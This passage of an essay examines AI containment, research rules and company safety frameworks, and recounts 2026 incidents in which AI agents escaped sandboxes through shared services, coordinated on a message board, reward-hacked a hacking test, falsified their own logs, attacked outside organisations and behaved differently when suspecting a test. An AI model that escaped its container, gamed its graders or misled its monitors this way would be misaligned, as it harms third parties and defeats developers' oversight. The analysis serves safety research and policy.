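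Others conclude that nobody should build such systems, at least until someone knows how to make them safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an international halt. Gumbau Mezquita's results imply that no algorithm can certify that a fully general, self-modifying system will stay safe, but the lack of a guarantee is a poor reason for a ban by itself. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, and people sensibly use their phones anyway. The case for not building superintelligence has to rest on how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that people's confidence in their phones carries over to superintelligence, but they acknowledge that their theorem cannot settle this.

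Vinge also thought bans would fail, because the military and economic advantages of automation are so great that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that restraint could let authoritarian regimes gain ground, but argues that even limited or temporary success could make a significant difference.

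### The value of delay and detection

*Superintelligence 13* compares capability control, such as containment, to slowing down AI research because both help in the short term while people look for better solutions. The guide adds that a controlled system might help people reach a more stable situation.

The time a container buys is valuable if developers use it to find out what is wrong with the system. Suppose a dangerous system has a 2% chance of escaping in any month, and its developers have a 20% chance of discovering the danger and shutting it down. If nobody intervenes, the system will almost certainly escape in the end. But the chance that the developers discover the danger first is

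20 / (20 + 2),

or about 91%. With a poor container that gives the system a 50% chance of escaping each month, this falls to 20 / 70, or about 29%. The better container is well worth having, although nobody can guarantee it.

The calculation depends heavily on the 20% figure. If the system behaves well whenever it might be observed, the developers' chance of discovering the danger could be close to 0.1% a month. The better container would then give them less than a 5% chance of finding out in time.

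## Proposed rules for the conduct of AI research

A good container helps only if the developer uses it, keeps looking for danger and stops when there is evidence of it. A company racing its competitors is reluctant to take the time this requires. Research rules are an attempt to settle these matters before any developer has a partly trained model it could lose by stopping.

Rules that apply only at release come too late to address some of the danger. By the time a company offers a coding agent to customers, the agent may already have spent months running programs in the company's data center. If the agent escaped during that time, people outside the company would bear much of the harm, but they have no say in whether the company runs the agent.

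In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, rules of conduct can lower the risk even though nobody can guarantee that a container will hold.

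### The model from biology

In 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on how most of the work could resume. Researchers would plan containment as part of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk, which the conference graded as minimal, low, moderate or high. They would combine physical barriers with biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The conference also ruled out some experiments for the time being, including cloning DNA from dangerous pathogens.

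The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. A researcher estimated the hazard and looked up the required levels. A committee at the researcher's institution checked the laboratory, and NIH reviewers estimated the hazard themselves before the agency paid for the work. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but a university scientist who ignored them could lose a grant.

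American laboratories now use four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, researchers use sealed cabinets or wear pressurized suits to study viruses such as Ebola.

Some of this carries over well to AI. Developers can choose precautions before an experiment starts, make them stricter for riskier work and postpone the most dangerous experiments. They can also combine a strong container with a weakened system, such as one that has never learned about computer security. Staff are also a risk in both fields. In 2003 and 2004, researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS in laboratories and carried it outside.

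But an undamaged cabinet that holds a virus on Monday will still hold it on Friday, whereas a model in training may have become better at finding flaws in its containment by then. An AI system might also behave differently because it is being tested.

Hazard is also harder to grade in advance in AI than in biology. A biologist can look up the organism that a gene came from, but developers have no such reference for a new model and learn much of what it can do only after training it. Anthropic's first policy required tests with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence.

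NIH began to relax its guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1978, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was less dangerous than people had feared. AI developers cannot count on a similar outcome, because a good safety record with one model may be weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

### Review boards and shared principles

Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, use Asilomar as a precedent for restricting AI research. They point out that scientists have largely kept to its rules despite the temptation to get ahead by breaking them. Their other model is the institutional review board, a committee that examines proposed experiments on people before they begin. These boards have managed to regulate university research since the 1970s despite limited formal powers.

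Yampolskiy and Fox propose similar boards for AI. A researcher would submit a plan to AI experts trained in the field's ethical problems, who would decide whether the project was narrow or might lead to AGI. Narrow projects, such as sorting mail or checking spelling, would go ahead. Work that might lead to AGI would face restrictions, which could be supervision, limits on funding, or a complete ban. Yampolskiy and Fox want the boards to encourage safety research, as long as its risks are not out of proportion to its benefits. The boards would also consider that an AI modeled on the human mind might be able to suffer, so that some experiments would be wrong for the AI's sake.

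The board has to classify a project before it starts, which is difficult. In the Super Mario example, a project that looks narrow produces something much more general, and a board might well have approved it without conditions. Current language models, by contrast, are general by design, so nearly every leading project would fall into the restricted class, and the board would need a way to choose between supervising a project and banning it. Yampolskiy and Fox list the possible restrictions but give no criteria for choosing among them.

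The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 came from a second conference at the same site, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Only some of the 23 principles concern how people do research. These call for cooperation and trust among researchers, and for rival teams to work together to avoid cutting corners on safety. They also call for developers to plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, and to keep strict control over systems that can improve or copy themselves.

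The principles lack most of the features that made the 1975 rules usable. They have no containment levels, no committee and no list of postponed experiments. A researcher could endorse all 23 and still not know whether a particular experiment needs an air gap.

### A checklist for developers

In *Boxing AIs*, Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi propose a checklist for developers of dangerous models, on the working assumption that the model may only appear to be aligned. They admit that most of the items will seem a bit obvious, but they think it is better to write them down.

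The checklist applies as soon as a model can do any one of several things: find and exploit flaws in well-defended computers without human help; help an undergraduate create a known biological or chemical weapon; acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles; or outdo most human experts at most mental tasks that take a person an hour. Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi reject a trigger based on the amount of computing used in training, because researchers do not agree on what amount would be dangerous.

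The proposed precautions fall into seven groups: oversight, monitoring, security, incidents, data, company policy and staff. Several deal with problems that a stronger sandbox would not solve.

One proposed rule is that the people who fix a model should not also test it, and ideally neither group should know the other's methods. Suppose testers catch a model lying, and engineers retrain it until it passes the same test. The model may have become more honest, or it may only have learned to lie in ways the test misses. A separate team with a different test might be able to tell which.

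Another proposed rule is "double oversight". One person talks to the model in a room that contains only a computer. A supervisor watches that person but cannot read the conversation, and cuts the connection if the person starts to behave oddly. The model cannot easily persuade a supervisor who never sees its words. This is a clever defense against a model that talks someone into pulling out a cable, but it would not stop an engineer from calmly copying down instructions for a bad repair, because the supervisor would see nothing odd in that.

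Other items ask developers to:

- test a model on a realistic copy of the internet before connecting it to the real one;
- have a second AI and a person approve each action in high-risk work, with two people for the most serious actions;
- bring in outside auditors regularly, for example each time the computing used in training doubles;
- give approved outsiders a way to shut the model down;
- practice shutdowns and report serious incidents to other developers and to governments.

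Having a person approve each action is practical for a short experiment but not for a long training run. If an agent takes a million actions and a person spends ten seconds checking each, the checking takes about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. A developer would have to reserve human approval for the riskiest actions and leave the rest to software.

Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi also want an absolute limit. A model should generally not reach Critical, the highest of the four risk levels in OpenAI's first framework, at any point in training. They allow exceptions for safety research under heavy monitoring. OpenAI has since passed this limit. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

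### How company safety frameworks work

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of AI capability to required safeguards. In the basic design described in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a company sets its thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, named its grades AI Safety Levels (ASLs) after the biosafety levels used in biology.

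OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

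Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer assigns a fixed list of safeguards to each future AI Safety Level, and uses the levels only to describe protections already in place. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit serious sabotage, and the fourth covers systems that could automate or greatly speed up research, particularly on AI. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do separately from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone.

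| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Promises to delay in two competitive situations | Requires safeguards at Critical |
| Use inside the company | Publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Considers the risk that a model used internally is misaligned |
| Release | Publishes an analysis of any significantly more capable model | Requires safeguards at High |
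| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by a safety group |

Anthropic also publishes a general risk report every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers sandboxing during training and the review a model goes through before staff can use it. The report gives outsiders a fairly detailed account of the company's precautions, but a reporting duty is weaker than a requirement to contain models.

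Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that cross the research-automation threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. The most likely situation is probably a close race in which some rivals are careless. In that case, the policy allows Anthropic to pause but does not require it to.

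### What has changed since the first versions

The largest retreat is on pausing development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research center, the first policy required Anthropic to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful will no longer be able to do useful safety research.

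That argument is reasonable for risks that depend on the most reckless company, such as the sale of a model that helps people make weapons. It is weaker for containment, because a company that keeps its own model in a sound container prevents that model from escaping, whatever its rivals do. If every company accepts the argument, none will pause.

Anthropic relaxed some smaller rules too. In 2024 it doubled the longest interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. In 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. But it has also extended the policy to cover AI that speeds up AI research and dangerous models that only staff can use. Employees can now report violations anonymously, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust,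 must now approve outside reviewers.

The change to OpenAI's safety framework most relevant to containment concerns persuasion. The first version, published in 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk, and its Critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Few abilities would be more useful to an AI trying to get past a human gatekeeper. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess this risk before release. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI did not even keep persuasion on its list of subjects for further research.

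*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. But the new version covers misaligned models inside the company much more fully than the first did. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review that otherwise raises concerns, calls this coverage much better and the new structure more sensible.

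OpenAI and Anthropic are still revising their rules. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026. A month later, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy on the speed of research.

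### One experiment under the rules

No developer follows all of these proposals, but a hypothetical experiment shows what they would involve. Suppose a company wants to train a coding model for four weeks on 200,000 computer security tasks. Its previous model could break into 3 of 50 well-protected practice systems. The company considers a model dangerous if it can break into a quarter of such systems.

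The research team first estimates the risk by comparing the new run with earlier ones, and puts the chance of reaching the dangerous level at 30%. Following the Asilomar principle, it plans containment for that possibility instead of waiting to see whether it happens.

A review board then reads the plan and asks whether a smaller run would answer the same question. It also asks whether the model needs to practice attacks at all, since finding flaws might be enough. The board approves the run on condition that the model has no internet connection, no single person can release it, and an outside auditor sees the test results.

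The board also writes down the stopping conditions before training begins. The run must stop at once if the model reaches any machine outside the container. It must also stop if the model breaks into 10 or more of the 50 practice systems, or if the testers cannot complete an evaluation on time. Without this last condition, a late evaluation would be a reason to continue the run.

After two weeks, a separate team tests the model and it succeeds 9 times, so the researchers are allowed to continue. But luck affects any test of this size. If the model's true success rate is 25%, it will succeed 9 or fewer times in about 16% of such tests, so the company could be training a dangerous model while following its own rule.

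A stricter limit would miss fewer dangerous models but cause more needless stops. If the run had to stop at 7 successes, a model with a true success rate of 25% would go undetected only about 2% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 10%, well below the dangerous level, would trigger a needless stop about 23% of the time, compared with about 2% under the looser limit. A larger test would reduce both kinds of error, but adding test systems would not help much if the model deliberately underperformed.

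Suppose the model scores 14 on the next test and the run stops. The researchers suspect that some of the answers were in its training data, and they want to discount five of its successes. They may be right, but they also want to finish their project, so someone else should decide. Before restarting, they would have to show the board what safeguards they had added, and the separate team would test the model on new practice systems.

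The two companies' actual policies would treat the same experiment differently. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during training if a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so its policy would impose special duties only if the model also crossed one of those thresholds, for instance by becoming able to automate AI research.

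### Objections and replies

Critics say the thresholds are too vague to bind anyone. Anthropic's research-automation threshold is a good example. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July wording, a model that greatly speeds up research does not cross the threshold if other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

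A common objection to fixed tests is that they go out of date, so a developer should instead have to make a convincing case that its model is safe. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it replaces a vague threshold with another vague term, "convincing". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the safeguard sections for generally giving no level of assurance. A usable rule might combine the two approaches by setting a simple limit that forces a pause and requiring the developer to make a broader argument for safety before resuming.

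Self-assessment is the more serious weakness. At both companies, executives who benefit from a release decide whether it is safe enough. The biologists' committees also sat inside the institutions they supervised, but NIH judged the hazard itself and controlled the money. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticism. But it requires a full review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the research-automation threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and cannot stop a run. Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi go further and would give vetted outsiders access to the shutdown system, though this would also give a company's rivals or an intruder a new target.

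Precautions can also be expensive, especially for small projects. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A small group would pay the same percentage for monitoring, but many other costs do not shrink with the project. If an imitation internet, a separate test team and an audit cost $2 million, they add 2% to the cost of a $100 million run and 200% to the cost of a $1 million run.

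Advocates reply that capability thresholds exempt most small groups, whose models never come near them. Shared containers and test sets would lower costs for the rest. The hard case is a small group that downloads a very capable model and trains it further, because it can reach a threshold without spending much money. Its experiment may be as dangerous as a large company's, so exempting it because of its size would leave a gap in the rules.

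Rules need openness so that others can check them, but a developer should keep some details secret for security, such as the settings of its tripwires and the flaws in its container. In one checklist, Segerie and Feuillade-Montixi ask for both strict confidentiality agreements and a safety team with incentives to report malpractice to the government if the company ignores its warnings. These demands are compatible if the agreements explicitly exempt such reports.

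Anthropic discloses each omission from its public reports and shows the complete version to at least 200 employees. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read the complete version. Sharing it with fewer people makes a leak less likely, but it also means fewer people could notice that something important is missing.

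## Whether containers held in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from environments meant to be sealed and broke into other organizations' computers. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether technical containment works against current models. The evidence is uneven because most of it comes from the companies that lost control, and companies write incident reports only when containment fails.

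### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, many of which had no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software by fetching packages from Artifactory, a storage service on OpenAI's internal network. Artifactory itself had an internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many of the sandboxes shared one Artifactory login.

The first signs came in May. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but it left a file there in the attempt. On May 12, another agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Agents that found such notes began to write their own, and Artifactory became a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through it, partly by using information from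 the board. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and some of the internet access.

On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software by exploiting a flaw in it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

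The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on July 4. On July 5, responders discovered the takeover and switched the service off. By July 6, they had rebuilt it, removed the shared login and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or what it meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

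Agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on July 8 and had a new message board later that day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes this as an undetected second breakout, two days after the clean-up. On July 10, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials that were already public and posted them on the board. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

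Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at OpenAI, where agents were by then taking over part of the research network. Investigators connected the two cases on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

OpenAI staff had therefore seen warning signs in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, all before the break-in. In the previous section's hypothetical experiment, the run must stop as soon as the model reaches any machine outside its container. That rule would have applied each time. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the run, and in June staff let the run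 continue after receiving an alert.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI's first disclosure described models looking for secret information that would help them cheat on ExploitGym. A later outside investigation differed slightly, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Two of the three investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

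Most of the agents already had a shortcut to the right answers. They concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. The agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

The test itself encouraged this. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

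All this is reward hacking, and it is more like the Super Mario example than a prisoner's escape. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behavior so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as nobody took it to mean that the model had developed malicious goals.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Most never found the main message board, but about 1,200 used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. Agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One paused over this until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A reader's comment on LessWrong about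 the *Brief independent investigation* highlights an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

Cooperation made the agents more capable. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think a lone agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the same milestones. A developer who tests agents one at a time and finds that none can get out may therefore learn little about what a thousand of them could do with a shared notice board.

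The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators studied contain false entries, which show an agent running one command when it had run another. The cases the investigators noticed were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, not people. But OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. The discrepancy matters because investigators rely on those logs to find out what happened.

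The investigation was serious but narrow. OpenAI chose the period and agreed on the questions, and this scope excluded the company's safeguards and the earlier events in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators had six days on site, could not question the main model and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but the explanation of why the container failed came from OpenAI. Another LessWrong reader objected to the terms and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

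### A shared service and learned behavior

Each sandbox had its own barriers, but Artifactory connected the sandboxes to one another and to the internet. A shared component like this can make several barriers fail at once. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from these sandboxes.

The repairs of July 5 and 6 addressed the flaws that responders knew about, but the agents found others within two days. The agents had also had practice, because part of the main model's training took place while the first message board existed. This was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. During one of its training runs, agents increasingly probed systems that were out of bounds and shared data with one another, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such behavior. The model kept what it had learned after Artifactory was rebuilt and the messages were erased.

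A container that held earlier models can also fail to hold a newer one, even if nobody changes the container. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of a model with conflicting instructions. Its operators had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service, but its task documents told it to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and it had seemed to work because earlier models gave up when they were blocked. This model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then published its work.

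### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The earliest incident took place in April, but Anthropic did not discover any of the three until late July. The two organizations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

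No model had to defeat a barrier, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environment, had left the machines with an ordinary internet connection. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic had accidentally run one of the trials that *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recommends, in which an agent is told it is offline but can reach a network.

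The three models involved responded differently to the possibility that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs of that test, it eventually recognized that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that the environment was staged, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realized the company was real.

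In the last case, the model stopped only after it had broken in. Anthropic finds this case mildly encouraging because the model was the newest of the three, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is a fair account of the cause. But operators will make such mistakes again, and the damage will then depend on what the model does when it discovers that it can get out of the container. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that carries out hundreds of thousands of runs can expect several such runs.

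Clearer instructions might have prevented some of this. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. OpenAI describes a similar problem in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet. The institute had not told the agents how they were allowed to use their internet access, and it gives this as a possible cause. Instructions are a poor barrier against a model trying to cause harm, but these models were mostly trying to finish a task.

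### The escape of September 20

OpenAI announced tighter sandboxes and better monitoring on August 18. A month later, another of its research models escaped. It was the company's first disclosed escape since those changes, as Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

*What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) retells the episode from OpenAI's incident report. The model's task was to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, in a training sandbox that was supposed to have no live internet access. When its search tool kept returning irrelevant results, the model looked for other routes. It found a network service that the restrictions did not block and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The chatbot correctly named the capital of France, which confirmed that the route worked, and the model then sent 18 more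 questions. Fourteen contained clues about the author, and in the other four the model asked for help with searching the web, loading pages or getting out of the sandbox by a different route.

In September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to TechSpot, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. That was five times the limit in OpenAI's August report, which said the company expected staff to pause a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

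This case apparently did little harm, but it is important because it tested a container that OpenAI had just strengthened. Detection had improved a great deal since July, when eight days passed between the start of the break-in and the alert that led OpenAI to it. But the network restrictions still had a gap, and OpenAI paused training again while it dealt with the problem.

### Sandbox tests and production safeguards

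Developers can estimate how often a model will try to get past a barrier by giving it many opportunities under controlled conditions. Incidents are a poor guide to this. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security, a security news site, reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The last two columns below are calculated from the reported rates, assuming that scenarios are independent.

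| Model | Rate per scenario | Chance of at least one case in 10 scenarios | In 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 27% | 96% |

The newer models do far better than Mythos 5, the model that published the booby-trapped package. Their improvement suggests that developers can remove much of the behavior. The difference between the two newer models is too small to mean much. A weakened sandbox gives models more opportunity to misbehave than a normal one, so these rates do not predict behavior in ordinary use, but a developer who saw a 3% rate would still want a working container.

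After the July incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model compromises out-of-bounds systems while taking ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get, compared with the lighter instructions OpenAI uses for research models. The technical report attributes this result to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in another. OpenAI also found that an automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs it checked.

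The value of a 100-fold reduction depends on the starting rate and the number of agents. If one agent in ten would otherwise attack outside systems, the reduction brings this down to one in 1,000, which still leaves about 20 attackers among 20,000 agents. In July, one agent set up the main message board, and hundreds of others joined it.

Testers have a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks hacking. But an instruction to stay within bounds should interfere much less with the test, and judging by the 100-fold figure, leaving it out seems to have a serious downside.

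### When a model suspects a test

According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

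A suspicious model may behave better than usual in order to pass. Suppose a model takes outside credentials in 1% of the cases where it suspects a test and in 20% of the cases where it does not. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, researchers will measure a rate of

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% = 1.76%,

which is less than a tenth of the rate when the model believes the situation is real.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Mythos 5 published its package because it had convinced itself that the surrounding systems were fake. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may, in a test, take credentials it would leave alone elsewhere, in which case 3.1% would overestimate the rate outside tests.

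Researchers could try to separate these effects by looking only at cases where the model expressed no suspicion of being tested. If it expresses suspicion in 96% of cases, a test with 1,000 scenarios would leave about 40, and the model may have suspected a test in some of those without writing it down. Researchers could also make tests more realistic, for example by using real systems, but Anthropic's three incidents show the risk of letting a model reach them. Evidence from real incidents avoids part of the problem because nobody staged them, but some of the models involved still believed they were in an exercise.

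### What goes unreported

Counting incidents makes containment look worse than it is, because containers that hold go unreported. Some of OpenAI's barriers stopped agents for a time. The first attempt to reach the internet through Artifactory failed on May 8, and three early attempts failed after the rebuild in July. On July 9, the network controls blocked an agent that had already taken over the machine running its sandbox, though it later found a way around them. Outsiders know about these small successes only because OpenAI investigated the failures that followed.

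Failures can go unreported too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts that outside researchers found on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible and that it had not disclosed the episode. In June, one of its agents also got past the restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and the authorities there heard about it only in September. Kahn counts dozens of further incidents that OpenAI has acknowledged since July. Regulators also depend on the companies for information. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the European Commission had to ask both companies for more detail about their breaches in October.

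Calculating a failure rate therefore requires knowing how many runs took place and how thoroughly they were searched. Anthropic's review comes closest to providing this. If its search missed half of the break-ins, the true rate would be about one run in 11,750 instead of one in 23,500. But that figure covers one company's tests over one period, and most of those tests may never have given the model a reason to look outside. It cannot be applied to OpenAI's sandboxes.

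### What each side can claim

Supporters of containment can fairly say that most of the causes were ordinary. OpenAI let supposedly separate sandboxes share a service with internet access, and Anthropic tested its models on machines it wrongly believed were offline. Ten years earlier, Babcock and colleagues had asked for isolation between tests and control over unintended channels. The incidents are discouraging evidence about lighter containment as companies actually used it, but none involved a machine with a real air gap, so they are not evidence that heavy containment fails.

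Sceptics can reply that companies will keep using the lighter grades, because agents need software and data to be useful. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. The agents repeatedly found previously unknown flaws in professionally made software, and they escaped again after two separate rounds of repairs. In October, OpenAI reported that its own models, when told to attack its new offline environment, escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better to discover such flaws in a drill than after someone has been harmed, but these results make it hard to believe that the drills have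 found every flaw.

These incidents give little support to either the impossibility theorem or the objection about operators. Unpatched software and open connections are enough to explain the escapes without invoking the limits of computing. The agents pressured one another, but the investigators found little sign that they tried to deceive people, and no staff member is known to have released a model at its request.

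Advocates of research rules have a stronger case. On June 27, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. They could have stopped the run, and the company would have lost one set of test results.

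## Experiments on whether people can be moved by what a system writes

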